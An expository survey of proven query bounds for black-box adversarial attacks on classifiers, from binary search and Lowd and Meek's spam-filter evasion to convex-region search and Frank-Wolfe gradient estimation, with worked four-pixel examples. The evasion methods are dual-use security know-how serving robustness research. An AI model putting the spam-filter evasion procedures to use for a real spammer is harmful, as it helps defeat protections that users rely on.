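# Convergence guarantees for black-box searches for adversarial examples

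## What it means to guarantee that an adversarial example is found

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph, and a person cannot tell the altered version from the original. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two independent groups. Biggio and colleagues showed how to evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem over the input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

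In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. Most black-box attacks are heuristics that work on most inputs in experiments, but nobody has proved that they will work on the next one. A smaller literature offers theorems that a search succeeds, or at least converges, within a bounded number of steps. For example, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) claim in *Contract And Conquer* that the number of iterations their attack needs has a fixed upper limit. These theorems differ a good deal in their conclusions and assumptions.

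### Distances, access and surrogates

Suppose a model F labels grey images of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). F labels an image "light" if the four values add up to at least 2, and "dark" otherwise. The image x = (0.55, 0.55, 0.50, 0.48) adds up to 2.08, so F labels it "light", which we assume is correct. Lowering every pixel by 0.03 reduces the sum to 1.96, so F labels the new image "dark", although the picture has hardly changed.

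How much the image has changed depends on the measure. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which is 0.03 for the evenly darkened image. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.06 for the same image. An attacker could also reach 1.96 by darkening only the last pixel by 0.12, and then both norms are 0.12. An attacker normally fixes a limit δ in one of the norms. The search region is the set of inputs within distance δ of x, and an adversarial example is an input in that region that the target model F labels differently from x, which F labels correctly. With δ = 0.05 in the l-infinity norm, the evenly darkened image is an adversarial example, but the image with one dark pixel is not.

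The two norms give distances on different scales for real images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each can change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the l-infinity distance is at most 0.031, while the l2 distance can reach about 12. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the size of the image.

The limit on the size of the change also makes it reasonable to call a different answer a misclassification. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the definition assumes that small changes do not alter the true class. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog".

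Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. Under score-based access, the target returns a probability for every class, so the attacker can tell whether a change has brought the label closer to flipping. Under label-only access, the target returns only the winning class. The four-pixel model would return "light" at a sum of 2.08 and again at 2.01, so the attacker couldn't tell that the second input was closer to flipping the label.

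An attacker who lacks the target's gradients can use a surrogate, a model that the attacker has full access to and has usually trained to imitate the target. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and hopes that the result transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial examples often transfer, even between models with different architectures and training data. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, repeat the objection that training a surrogate can take a considerable number of queries before the attacker produces a single adversarial example.

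### The five parts of a guarantee

A full statement of a guarantee answers five questions, and published theorems answer them very differently.

The most demanding guarantee is that the search finds the nearest adversarial example. Maho and colleagues set this as their goal, call the problem hard, and prove that their attack converges to the nearest example when the boundary between labels is a hyperplane. If the boundary is curved but smooth and convex, they claim only convergence to a local minimum. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, prove convergence to a stationary point, where no small permitted move shortens the distance to x, to first order. Such a point can lie well outside the limit δ, so the theorem can hold even when the attacker has not found an adversarial example.

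A bound also needs a unit, such as queries or iterations. A query is one input sent to the target and one answer back, and it is what a service charges for or restricts. An iteration is one round of an algorithm, and the work it involves varies greatly. Round t of HopSkipJumpAttack uses 100 times the square root of t queries to estimate a direction, so a hundred rounds would use about 67,000 queries for these estimates alone. In other attacks, one iteration includes retraining a surrogate.

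A guarantee may also hold only with some probability, because many searches draw random perturbations. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes an attack that sends the target random inputs from a chosen distribution and uses the answers to estimate a lower bound on the probability that an input drawn from that distribution is adversarial. An attack that succeeds with probability 0.9 on each input can still fail on about ten inputs in a hundred, and those failures are not evidence of anything special about the target.

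The assumptions may concern the target, the surrogate or the search region, and an attacker can check only some of them. Chen and colleagues assume that the target's score function is twice differentiable with a gradient that does not change too abruptly, which an attacker who sees only labels cannot confirm. Assumptions about a surrogate are easier to test because the attacker owns it.

A theorem can either prove or assume that the search region contains an adversarial example.

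### No search succeeds where no adversarial example exists

If δ = 0.01 in the l-infinity norm for the four-pixel image, the attacker can now take at most 0.04 off the sum, which leaves 2.04. The classifier labels every image in the search region "light", so no method can find an adversarial example there, whatever its budget and however good its surrogate.

Every theorem that concludes "the search finds an adversarial example" needs a premise that ensures one exists in the search region. The premise may be explicit, as when the attacker already holds a misclassified input inside the region, or it may be implied by a condition that appears to concern something else, such as the training of the surrogate. A quick test is to imagine a target that gives every input in the region the same label. If that target satisfies all the premises, the theorem is false.

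Targets like this exist outside toy examples. Some researchers build networks with a known Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the output can change as the input moves. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states that if the sign of a score f(x) decides between two classes, the label cannot change within a distance of |f(x)| divided by that constant. In the four-pixel model, the score is the sum minus 2, or 0.08 at x. Moving every pixel by some amount moves the sum by four times as much, so the constant for the l-infinity norm is 4 and the safe radius is 0.02. *LipNeXt* applies the idea, in the l2 norm, to image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and reports their certified robust accuracy. This is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which the calculation proves that no label change exists within a given radius, so any attack confined to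 that radius must fail on them.

Such a proof is a robustness certificate, which establishes that every input within the radius gets the same label. A success guarantee instead concerns one point and a procedure that reaches it within a stated number of steps. The absence of a certificate does not imply that an attack will work. Brau and colleagues explain that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest label change, and often an underestimate. For example, a network might have a certified radius of 0.02 at some input while its nearest adversarial example lies at 0.3. If perturbations were limited to 0.1, there would be no certificate for that limit and no adversarial example within it. Each adversarial example that an attack finds gives an upper bound on the same distance.

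Brau and colleagues define a complete verifier as a program that either proves the label is constant within a given radius or returns a counterexample. Such a verifier needs the network's weights. Even with them, the task is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, according to a proof by Katz and colleagues that Brau and colleagues cite. No known algorithm solves all NP-complete problems of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with their size. If the task is not easy in general even with full access to the network, a theorem that guarantees fast success using queries alone must rely on strong assumptions.

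### Why prove anything, if one query settles the matter

An attacker who already has an adversarial example can check it without a theorem by measuring its distance from x, sending it to the target and reading the label. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly contest for verification programs that applies the same principle. When programs disagree, a claim that a network violates a property counts as correct if and only if it comes with a valid counterexample. The organisers ignored the outputs that programs listed for their counterexamples and recomputed them by running the networks on the inputs.

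An attack can therefore be good without having a guarantee. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted labels. It takes random steps along the border between correctly classified and misclassified images, keeping the steps that work and discarding the rest. On standard vision tasks, it produced perturbations about as small as those of gradient-based attacks. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) points out that this kind of random walk has no convergence guarantee, but the images it yields are still adversarial.

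A guarantee is useful both before a search begins and after one has failed. Beforehand, it helps an attacker or an auditor plan how many queries to allow. Maho and colleagues say the early Boundary Attack results took around a million queries per image. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute when they wrote. At that rate a million queries take more than nine hours, so it helps to know in advance whether 100,000 would be enough. A bound far above the number of queries that attacks need in practice doesn't help with this planning.

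A failed search is harder to interpret. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a typical score-based search, which tries random square-shaped changes inside the search region, keeps those that improve the score, and stops when it finds an adversarial example or runs out of iterations. If it runs out, the region may contain no adversarial example, or the attack may have been too weak or badly set up. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in applying them. They also show that random testing can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure.

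A set of problems in the verification contest illustrates the same point. Its designers planted counterexamples in small networks so that standard gradient attacks would struggle to find them. Every problem in the set has a counterexample, so an attack that finds none has missed it.

Sometimes an adversarial example is known to exist even when attacks fail to find one. The developers of a defence called AI-Guardian reported that attacks succeeded less than 30 percent of the time even at an l-infinity distance of 2.0, twice the range of pixel values. At that distance an attacker can replace the picture with any other, including one from another class, so the attacks were probably faulty. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) reports an attack that succeeded 92 percent of the time at a distance of 0.25, on the harder task of producing a particular wrong label.

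Some theorems could guarantee that a search finds an adversarial example within a proven bound if one exists, with all other premises checkable by the attacker. If those premises held and the search passed the bound without success, the attacker could conclude that no adversarial example exists. The failed search would then amount to a robustness certificate obtained through queries alone. Complete verification is hard, which is a reason to expect few theorems this strong for general networks.

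### Binary search: ten queries and no control over distance

The simplest proof that a search succeeds in a bounded number of steps uses binary search. Label-only attacks commonly start with binary search, and *RED-Attack* (2019) describes the procedure for a source image and a reference image from another class.

Let z be an input at distance 1 from x that the target labels differently from x. Each point on the straight segment between them is a blend of the two images. The search queries the midpoint of this segment. If the target gives the midpoint the same label as x, the midpoint replaces the near end, which starts as x; otherwise it replaces the far end, which starts as z. In both cases the new segment is half as long, and its two ends still have different labels. After k queries its length is 1/2^k, so ten queries bring it to just under 0.001. The search returns the far end, which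 the target has already misclassified.

The proof assumes only that the two ends have different labels and that the target always gives the same answer to the same input. The border between the labels can be arbitrarily jagged, and the number of pixels doesn't matter. Ten more queries shrink the remaining segment to about a millionth. The bound is stated in queries, success is certain, and the attacker no longer has to assume that an adversarial example exists after querying z. On most of the five questions, this guarantee is better than any known for sophisticated attacks.

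It lacks a limit on the distance from x. In the four-pixel example, if z is the all-black image, the search stops when every pixel has lost about 4 percent of its brightness. The l-infinity distance is then roughly 0.021, close to the smallest possible value of 0.02. If z is instead x with its last pixel turned black, the label changes only when that pixel has fallen by 0.08. With δ = 0.05, the search from the black image therefore succeeds and the search from the other image fails, although the region and the adversarial examples in it are the same.

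The search can also miss a closer example on its own segment. Suppose the label changes at position 0.1, changes back at 0.2 and changes again at 0.7. The midpoint still has the label of x, so the search discards everything below 0.5 and converges to 0.7. *Closing the Gap* (2023) uses blended images to illustrate a further problem for an attacker who wants one particular wrong label. The blends are so distorted at this stage that the search may end at a border between the desired class and a third class, far from the class of x.

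Closing the remaining distance takes the most queries. HopSkipJumpAttack runs a binary search in every round and moves along the border between searches. Chen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, starting from an image of a chosen wrong class. The median l-infinity distance was still 0.329, or about 84 of the 255 brightness steps, after 1,000 queries, and fell to 0.091 after 20,000.

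A success rate of 100 percent therefore means little without a distance limit, because anyone with one correctly labelled image from another class can achieve it in a single query by sending that image. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to report distortion instead of success rates for attacks without a limit. In one comparison by Chistyakova and Pautov, on ImageNet with about 500 queries per image, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on every image. Its mean l-infinity distance was 0.539 in the version that minimises l2 distance and 0.361 in the version that minimises l-infinity distance, so the most altered pixel typically changed by about a third to a half of its range.

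## Classifiers with a convex region: success in polynomially many queries

Binary search between two images finds a misclassified input but doesn't control how far it is from x. Guaranteeing a distance close to the smallest possible requires an assumption about the shape of the target's regions. The earliest such theorems come from research on spam filters and assume that the boundary is flat or that one region is convex.

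### Reverse-engineering a linear spam filter

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) consider a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter while changing it as little as possible. The spammer opens an account that the filter protects, sends test messages to it and sees which ones arrive, and so has label-only access to the filter. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through.

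There is no fixed limit δ here. The spammer has an ideal message x, the best sales pitch, and a cost for each departure from it. If z is an altered message with D numerical features, its cost is

a(z) = a₁|z₁ − x₁| + a₂|z₂ − x₂| + … + a_D|z_D − x_D|.

The weights a₁ to a_D let some changes add more to the cost than others. Removing the product's name, for example, would hurt the pitch more than removing an ordinary word. If every weight is 1, the cost is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The spammer wants the lowest-cost message that the filter lets through.

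A linear filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek recover the weights from labels alone. The spammer takes the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the message that got through. The label flips within D queries, and the feature that changed last must have a non-zero weight. The spammer can set the size of that weight to 1, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no label.

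Next, a binary search on this feature finds a message that barely gets through. Moving the feature by one more unit puts the message about one unit of score below the threshold. From there, the spammer moves each of the other features separately until the filter blocks the message. If a feature has to move by 0.5 to raise the score by one unit, its weight is 2.

Once the spammer knows the weights, he needs to change only one feature of x, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Suppose the score has to fall by 6, and one feature has weight 3 and costs 2 per unit of change, while another has weight 1 and costs 1 per unit. Changing only the first by 2 units costs 4, changing only the second by 6 units costs 6, and any mixture costs something in between. Lowd and Meek conclude that a polynomial number of queries is enough to bring the cost as close to the minimum as the spammer likes.

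Real spam filters often use yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, and these cannot be changed gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that with such features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. They still guarantee finding a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes count equally. Their search starts from the message that got through. It undoes a change, or replaces two changes with a single new one, whenever the filter still lets the result through. If the current message had more than twice the minimum number of changes, the best change in the message with the fewest changes would help it pass the filter at least as much as the two weakest changes in the current message combined, so another replacement would be possible.

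They tested this search on two filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum-entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. The simulated spammer could add or remove words from a list of 23,000. Over 1,000 runs per filter, the median number of words changed was 14 percent above the minimum for naive Bayes and 17 percent for maximum entropy. The worst run was 50 percent above the minimum, compared with a proven limit of 100 percent. The median numbers of queries were 261,000 and 119,000, and one run took about 6.5 million. When the spammer used a list of only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000.

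These figures leave out 16.3 percent of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6 percent of the maximum-entropy runs, in which the spammer never found a first feature that flipped the label. While searching for that feature, the spammer could swap only words in the body of the message, whereas the theorem assumes control over every feature.

### Multi-line search when the flagged region is convex

Recovering the weights works because a linear filter consists of only D + 1 numbers. With no restriction on the filter, the search can take exponentially many queries. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that lets exactly two messages through, one of which the spammer already has. The other may have a far lower adversarial cost, but the spammer can find it only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search of the 2^D possible messages with D yes-or-no features.

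*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies targets between these extremes. These classifiers split the space into a flagged region and an evading region, and one of the two is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The family includes linear classifiers, anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere, and classifiers that flag an input only if it fails each of several linear tests. The attacker knows that the target belongs to this family but not which member it is. Nelson and colleagues cite a result by Rademacher and Goyal that learning the whole boundary of a general convex region takes exponentially many queries, so they search directly for an evading input close to the attacker's original.

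An evading input is near-optimal if its cost is at most 1 + η times the minimum cost of evasion. With η = 0.1, its cost is at most 10 percent above that minimum. The attacker starts with an upper and a lower bound on the minimum. The upper bound is the cost of an evading input that the attacker already has, so the theorem assumes that one exists. The lower bound must be greater than zero, which requires x to lie strictly inside the flagged region. If x were on the border, evading inputs could have arbitrarily small cost, and none could be within 10 percent of the minimum.

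Suppose the flagged region is the convex one, the cost is l1, and the bounds are 100 and 1. Multi-line search then works as follows.

1. The attacker picks the geometric mean of the two bounds, which is 10.
2. The attacker queries inputs that differ from x in a single feature, raised or lowered just enough to cost 10. There are 2D of these, and they are the corners of the l1 ball of cost 10, the set of all inputs that cost at most 10.
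3. If one of the corners evades, the minimum cost is at most 10. The attacker replaces the upper bound with 10 and sends no more queries at this cost.
4. If the target flags all 2D corners, the minimum cost is at least 10, and the attacker replaces the lower bound.
5. The attacker repeats the process with the new pair of bounds until their ratio is at most 1 + η, and returns the cheapest evading input found.

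Convexity justifies step 4. Every input in the l1 ball is a weighted average of the ball's corners, and a convex region that contains some points also contains all their weighted averages. In the four-pixel model, for example, darkening every pixel of x by 0.01 produces an image at l1 distance 0.04 from x. This image is the average of four images, each with a different pixel of x darkened by 0.04. If the target labels those four images "light" and its "light" region is convex, it also labels their average "light".

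Convexity also saves queries after step 3. If the target flagged a corner at cost 10, it flags the whole segment from x to that corner. The attacker can permanently drop that direction, since it contains no evading input at a cost below the new upper bound.

In the four-pixel model, x has a sum of 2.08 and the label changes below 2. The eight corners of the l1 ball of radius 0.05 around x have sums of 2.03 or 2.13. The target labels them all "light", so eight queries are enough to prove that no image within that distance is "dark". At distance 0.10, darkening any one pixel gives a sum of 1.98, which is "dark". The minimum distance lies between these two, at 0.08.

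An attacker with a fixed l1 limit δ therefore needs only one round. If a target in this family flags all 2D corners at l1 distance δ, the search region contains no adversarial example, so the failed search certifies robustness within that limit.

### Counting the queries

Each round takes the square root of the ratio between the bounds. Starting from 100, the ratio falls to 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.155 and then 1.075, which is below 1.1 after six rounds. In general the number of rounds is

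L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C_high / C_low) / log₂(1 + η) )⌉,

where C_high and C_low are the starting bounds and the outer brackets mean rounding up. Here log₂ 100 is 6.64 and log₂ 1.1 is 0.1375. Their ratio is 48.3, whose logarithm to base 2 is 5.6, so L = 6. The double logarithm keeps L small even for very wide starting ranges.

A round uses at most 2D queries, so multi-line search finishes within 2DL queries, or 12D for these numbers. That is 48 queries for the four-pixel image and about 1.8 million for a colour photograph with 150,528 numbers. This bound holds with certainty. For a linear target, the known evading input shows which way to move each feature, so half the directions suffice.

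Nelson and colleagues also give a variant that halves the range along one direction K times before it checks the others. If the new lower bound holds in all the other directions, the search has completed K steps at once. Otherwise, it eliminates at least one direction. With K near the square root of L, the number of queries grows like D√L instead of DL. This helps only at high precision. For L = 6, the bound is 12D + 6 queries, no better than before. With η = 0.0001 and the same starting range, L is 16, and the bound falls from 32D to 18D + 16.

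An attacker who lacks a starting bound can find one with few queries. To find a lower bound, the attacker tries rapidly shrinking costs until the target flags every corner. To find an evading input, the attacker tries rapidly growing costs until a corner evades. If the target flags everything, the second search never ends, although each round rules out evading inputs in a larger ball.

No method can do much better than multi-line search. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), by the same group, proves that every algorithm needs at least max(D, L) queries in the worst case. The proof constructs two classifiers that give identical answers to all the queries but share no near-optimal input.

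Suppose an attacker sends fewer than D queries to a target that flags everything costing less than C_high, so the cheapest evading input costs C_high. The attacker can't rule out a second target, whose flagged region is the smallest convex set containing the flagged queries and the ball of cost C_low. In two dimensions with one query, this could be a narrow shape that stretches from x towards the queried point. With fewer than D queries, the shape always extends no further than the ball in some direction, so the second target's cheapest evading input costs only C_low. Any near-optimal input for the second target costs less than C_high and is therefore flagged by the first, so no single answer can be right for both.

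The binary search requires L queries. If the target flags a query exactly when its cost is at or below the geometric mean of the current bounds, no answer can reduce the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound below its square root.

For a photograph represented by 150,528 numbers and L = 6, the worst case therefore lies between 150,528 and about 1.8 million queries. Few attacks have upper and lower bounds this close together.

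### Cutting down a convex evading region

Checking corners fails if the evading region is the convex one. Suppose a detector accepts only inputs inside a small sphere. As the l1 ball around x grows, it will usually touch the sphere on a face while all its corners are still outside. The detector then flags every corner even though the ball already contains an evading input.

For this case, Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method by Bertsimas and Vempala. The outer loop is still a binary search on the cost. For each proposed cost C, the method checks whether any evading input has a cost of at most C.

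The attacker begins with a candidate set, a bounded part of the evading region large enough to contain every lower-cost evading input. The attacker then samples points from this set with a random walk. Each step picks a random direction from the current point and moves to a random position on that line inside the set. The attacker queries the classifier to check whether a position is inside. If one of the sampled points has a cost of at most C, the attacker has a new upper bound.

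If none does, the attacker averages the samples to find a point z near the centre of the candidate set. The attacker can compute the gradient of its own cost function at z without any queries. It uses this gradient to make a flat cut through z, then discards the side that cannot contain inputs with a lower cost than z. With high probability, this removes at least a third of the volume. The remaining set is still convex, so the attacker can sample from it and cut again.

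The attacker can stop after a number of cuts roughly proportional to D. The argument assumes that the evading region contains a ball of some radius r. After enough cuts without success, the attacker concludes that no evading input has cost at most C, and C becomes the new lower bound. This conclusion holds only with high probability, whereas the corner test gives certainty.

The search makes about D cuts, each cut needs about D samples, and each sample takes about D³ steps of the random walk, so the total is about D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten features, that is around 100,000 queries. For the colour photograph it is nearly 10²⁶, which is too many to be practical even though the bound is polynomial. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (2017) later reduced the number of queries needed to minimise a convex function over a convex set to about D², again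 ignoring logarithmic factors, which would be about 2 × 10¹⁰ for the photograph.

An attacker who does not know which region is convex can run both methods, and for l1 cost the total number of queries is still polynomial.

### Why l2 cost can need exponentially many queries

The cutting method works for any convex cost function, including l1, l2 and l-infinity costs. The choice of norm matters far more when the flagged region is convex. In D dimensions, an l1 ball is the convex hull of its 2D corners, so if all the corners are flagged, the whole ball is too. An l2 ball has no corners, and any finite set of flagged points leaves gaps near its surface where evading inputs could be.

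Nelson and colleagues use these gaps to prove a lower bound. Suppose the target flags every input at l2 distance less than R from x. To be sure that a point at distance R is at most 1 + η times as far from x as the nearest evading input, the attacker must rule out evading inputs closer than R/(1 + η). The flagged queries do this only if their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, includes the whole ball of radius R/(1 + η) around x.

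Each query can cover only a limited patch of the surface. With η = 0.1, the patch is a round cap extending about 25 degrees from its centre, as seen from x. If the caps leave any direction uncovered, a flat cut there could remove a slice of the flagged region without changing any answer the attacker has received, and the nearest evading input would then be closer than R/1.1.

In high dimensions a cap of 25 degrees covers a tiny share of the sphere, so the attacker needs a huge number of them. The minimum number of queries is

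( (1 + η)² / ((1 + η)² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2).

For η = 0.1, this is about 2.4^(D − 2), or roughly 7 million queries for 20 features and about 10³⁷ for 100. The l-infinity norm has a similar problem because its ball is a cube with 2^D corners. Its lower bound grows like 1.47^D for η = 0.1.

The bound applies only to near-optimal attacks, so an attacker who accepts a higher cost can avoid it. Multi-line search comes within a factor of about √D of the minimum l2 cost using only the 2D directions that each change a single feature. This factor is 2 for the four-pixel image and 388 for the photograph.

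The exponential query count is also a worst case over all convex flagged regions, and it arises because the attacker doesn't know which convex shape the target has. A linear target also has a convex flagged region, but an attacker who has recovered its weights can compute the nearest evading input in any norm without sending another query.

### What fails for neural networks

A linear classifier with many classes assigns each class an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. A typical neural network ends with such a classifier, so its class regions are convex in the features that the last layer receives. But the attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers map pixels to features nonlinearly, so a convex set of features can correspond to a region of images with dents, holes or several separate pieces. Nelson and colleagues left a related question open for support vector machines, which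 can be linear in a very large feature space without being linear in the input.

A small change to the four-pixel model can break multi-line search. Suppose darkening every pixel of x by 0.01 gives an image at l1 distance 0.04 from x, and the target also labels a tiny pocket of images around that one "dark". The eight corners of the l1 ball of radius 0.05 around x lie outside the pocket, so the target still labels them "light". The attacker wrongly concludes that no "dark" image is closer to x than 0.05 and returns one at a distance of at least 0.08, about twice the true minimum. A pocket closer to x would make the error larger.

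The search still stops after at most 2DL queries, and the image it returns is misclassified, because the attacker has seen the target's answer for it. But the lower bounds are no longer valid, so the attacker loses both the guarantee of near-optimality and the certificate after a failed search. The remaining guarantee is close to that of an ordinary binary search.

The cutting method fails at a different step. If the evading region has several pieces, a random walk may never reach the piece that contains the lowest-cost input. The average of the samples may also fall outside the region, and a cut through that average may then remove very little volume. The cuts remain valid, since they depend only on the cost function.

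An attacker can disprove convexity by finding two inputs with the same label and an input with another label on the segment between them. Confirming convexity is much harder. *Lower Bounds for Convexity Testing* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2024) considers the easier problem of distinguishing convex sets from sets that differ substantially from every convex set. The best known methods for this need a number of queries that grows exponentially in roughly the square root of the dimension. Even passing such a test would not be enough here, because a region with one tiny pocket hardly differs from a convex one, and the pocket may contain the nearest adversarial example.

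Image classifiers also restrict which inputs an attacker can send. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can query any point, but acknowledge that a real attacker may have to send genuine objects such as emails. Pixels have a limited range, so the corner test fails even for a linear target. In the four-pixel model, a completely white image has a sum of 4. Turning one pixel black only lowers the sum to 3, so no permitted change to a single pixel makes the image "dark", although darkening all four to 0.49 does. Changing every number in a colour photograph by 8 brightness steps has an l1 cost of about 4,700, and the corners at that cost would need a pixel thousands of times brighter than white.

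Guarantees for neural networks therefore need a basis other than convexity. Some assume a smooth boundary, and *Contract and Conquer* uses a surrogate model that the attacker retrains as the search region shrinks.

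## Attacks that estimate gradients: convergence to a stationary point

Many black-box attacks on neural networks do not assume convexity. The attacker picks a loss function that is low where the target misclassifies, then tries to reduce this loss starting from x, using queries to estimate the gradient. The convergence theorems for these attacks assume that the loss, or the boundary between labels, is smooth. Under that assumption, the search approaches a stationary point, which may not be an adversarial example.

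### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose the target returns scores, and let f(z) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. This margin is negative exactly when the target misclassifies z. For the four-pixel model, a suitable f is the sum of the pixels minus 2.

The attacker estimates the gradient's entry for one pixel by querying f with that pixel raised by a small amount h, querying it again with the pixel lowered by h, and dividing the difference by 2h. In the four-pixel model every entry is 1. A full gradient takes 2d queries for an image of d numbers, which is 8 here and 301,056 for a colour photograph with d = 150,528.

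Changing all the pixels at once in a random direction is cheaper. The attacker draws a vector u of length 1, queries z + hu and z − hu, and computes

d · ( f(z + hu) − f(z − hu) ) / 2h · u.

The fraction approximates the slope of f in the direction u. Multiplying it by u gives a vector, and the factor d compensates for the small share of the gradient that a random direction captures. The average over all directions is the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of f, and this gradient approaches the true gradient of f as h shrinks.

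An estimate from a single sample can be far from the true gradient. If u is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the four-pixel model, the slope is 2 and the estimate is (4, 4, 4, 4). If u is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the changes cancel and the estimate is zero. Attackers therefore average b samples, which leaves an error of about √(d/b) times the length of the gradient. For a photograph, the error is larger than the gradient until b reaches about 150,000. With 25 samples, the estimate typically makes an angle of about 89 degrees with the true gradient, so it is only slightly better than a random direction. An attacker with a surrogate can use the surrogate's gradient to choose better directions.

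### The Frank-Wolfe attack

*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) combines this estimator with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a function over a convex set. (HopSkipJumpAttack is by a different group, whose first author is also called Chen.) The convex set is the search region, so the attack needs no assumption about the shape of the target's regions. For an l-infinity limit δ, each iteration has four steps.

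1. The attacker estimates the gradient at the current image z from b samples.
2. The attacker blends the estimate with those of earlier iterations, giving weight β to the old average and 1 − β to the new estimate. This blending, called momentum, reduces the noise.
3. The attacker finds the image v in the search region where f would be lowest if it were a straight slope. In v, every pixel differs from x by exactly δ, in the direction that lowers f.
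4. The attacker moves z a fraction λ of the way towards v.

The new image is a weighted average of two images in the search region, so it also lies in the region. In the four-pixel model with δ = 0.05, v is x with every pixel darkened by 0.05. A step with λ = 0.5 darkens every pixel by 0.025, which brings the sum to 1.98 and changes the label to "dark".

Chen and colleagues measure progress by the Frank-Wolfe gap, the largest drop in f that the slope at z predicts for any move within the search region. In the example the gap is 0.2 at x, 0.1 after the half step and 0 at v. A point is stationary for this problem exactly when its gap is zero.

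Their theorem bounds the smallest gap that the search encounters in n iterations. On average over the random samples, it is at most

(R / √n) · ( 2√(C·M·Δ) + C·(M + γ) ).

Here R is the l2 diameter of the search region, and Δ is the difference between f(x) and the lowest value of f in the region. M is a smoothness constant, meaning the gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. γ is an upper bound on the length of the gradient, and C = (3 − β)/(1 − β), which is 3 without momentum. The convergence bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

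The proof uses smoothness to show that each step lowers f by at least λ times the gap, minus one error term for the curvature of f and another for the inaccurate gradient. Since f can fall by at most Δ in total, the gap cannot stay large throughout a long search. Choosing λ proportional to 1/√n keeps the curvature term small. To control the gradient error, the theorem uses b = nd samples per iteration and a probe distance of h = 1/(d√n).

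### Sixty million samples in theory, 500 in practice

The attack takes nd samples in each of n iterations, or n²d in total, which Chen and colleagues describe as linear in the dimension. For a photograph with d = 150,528 and n = 20, that is about 60 million samples. Each sample uses two queries, so the attack needs about 120 million queries. Halving the bound on the gap takes 16 times as many queries. The count also leaves out R, which is 2δ√d for an l-infinity region and so also grows with the size of the image.

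Chen and colleagues used 25 samples per iteration in their experiments. At that rate, 20 iterations take 500 samples, or 1,000 queries, which is about 120,000 times fewer than the theorem requires.

The prescribed probe distance, h, is another obstacle. With these numbers, h is about 1.5 millionths. Spread over 150,528 values, it changes a typical value by about a millionth of one of the 255 brightness steps. An online service that accepts ordinary image files would round such changes away.

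Even with all the prescribed samples, the theorem's bound is weak at first. The gap can never exceed R·γ, the diameter of the region times the steepest slope. The bound is at least C·R·γ/√n, so it improves on this trivial limit only once √n exceeds C. Without momentum, this takes more than 9 iterations, and after 20 the bound is still at most a third below the trivial limit. The ImageNet experiments used β = 0.999, which makes C about 2,000, so the bound would be uninformative for about the first four million iterations.

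The assumptions are also hard to satisfy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that general neural networks are not smooth in the required sense. They cite evidence that batch normalisation, a common rescaling step inside networks, makes the training landscape smoother, and argue that the same holds with respect to the inputs. But a network with ReLU units still has kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite M holds across them.

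For γ, the proof assumes a limit on the gradient only at the all-black image and uses smoothness to extend it to the search region. This step treats R as a limit on the distance between the black image and z, which is wrong for a small region around a bright image. In the four-pixel model with δ = 0.05, for example, R is 0.2, but x is 1.04 from black. Using the diameter of the space of all images instead of R in this step repairs the proof but makes γ larger.

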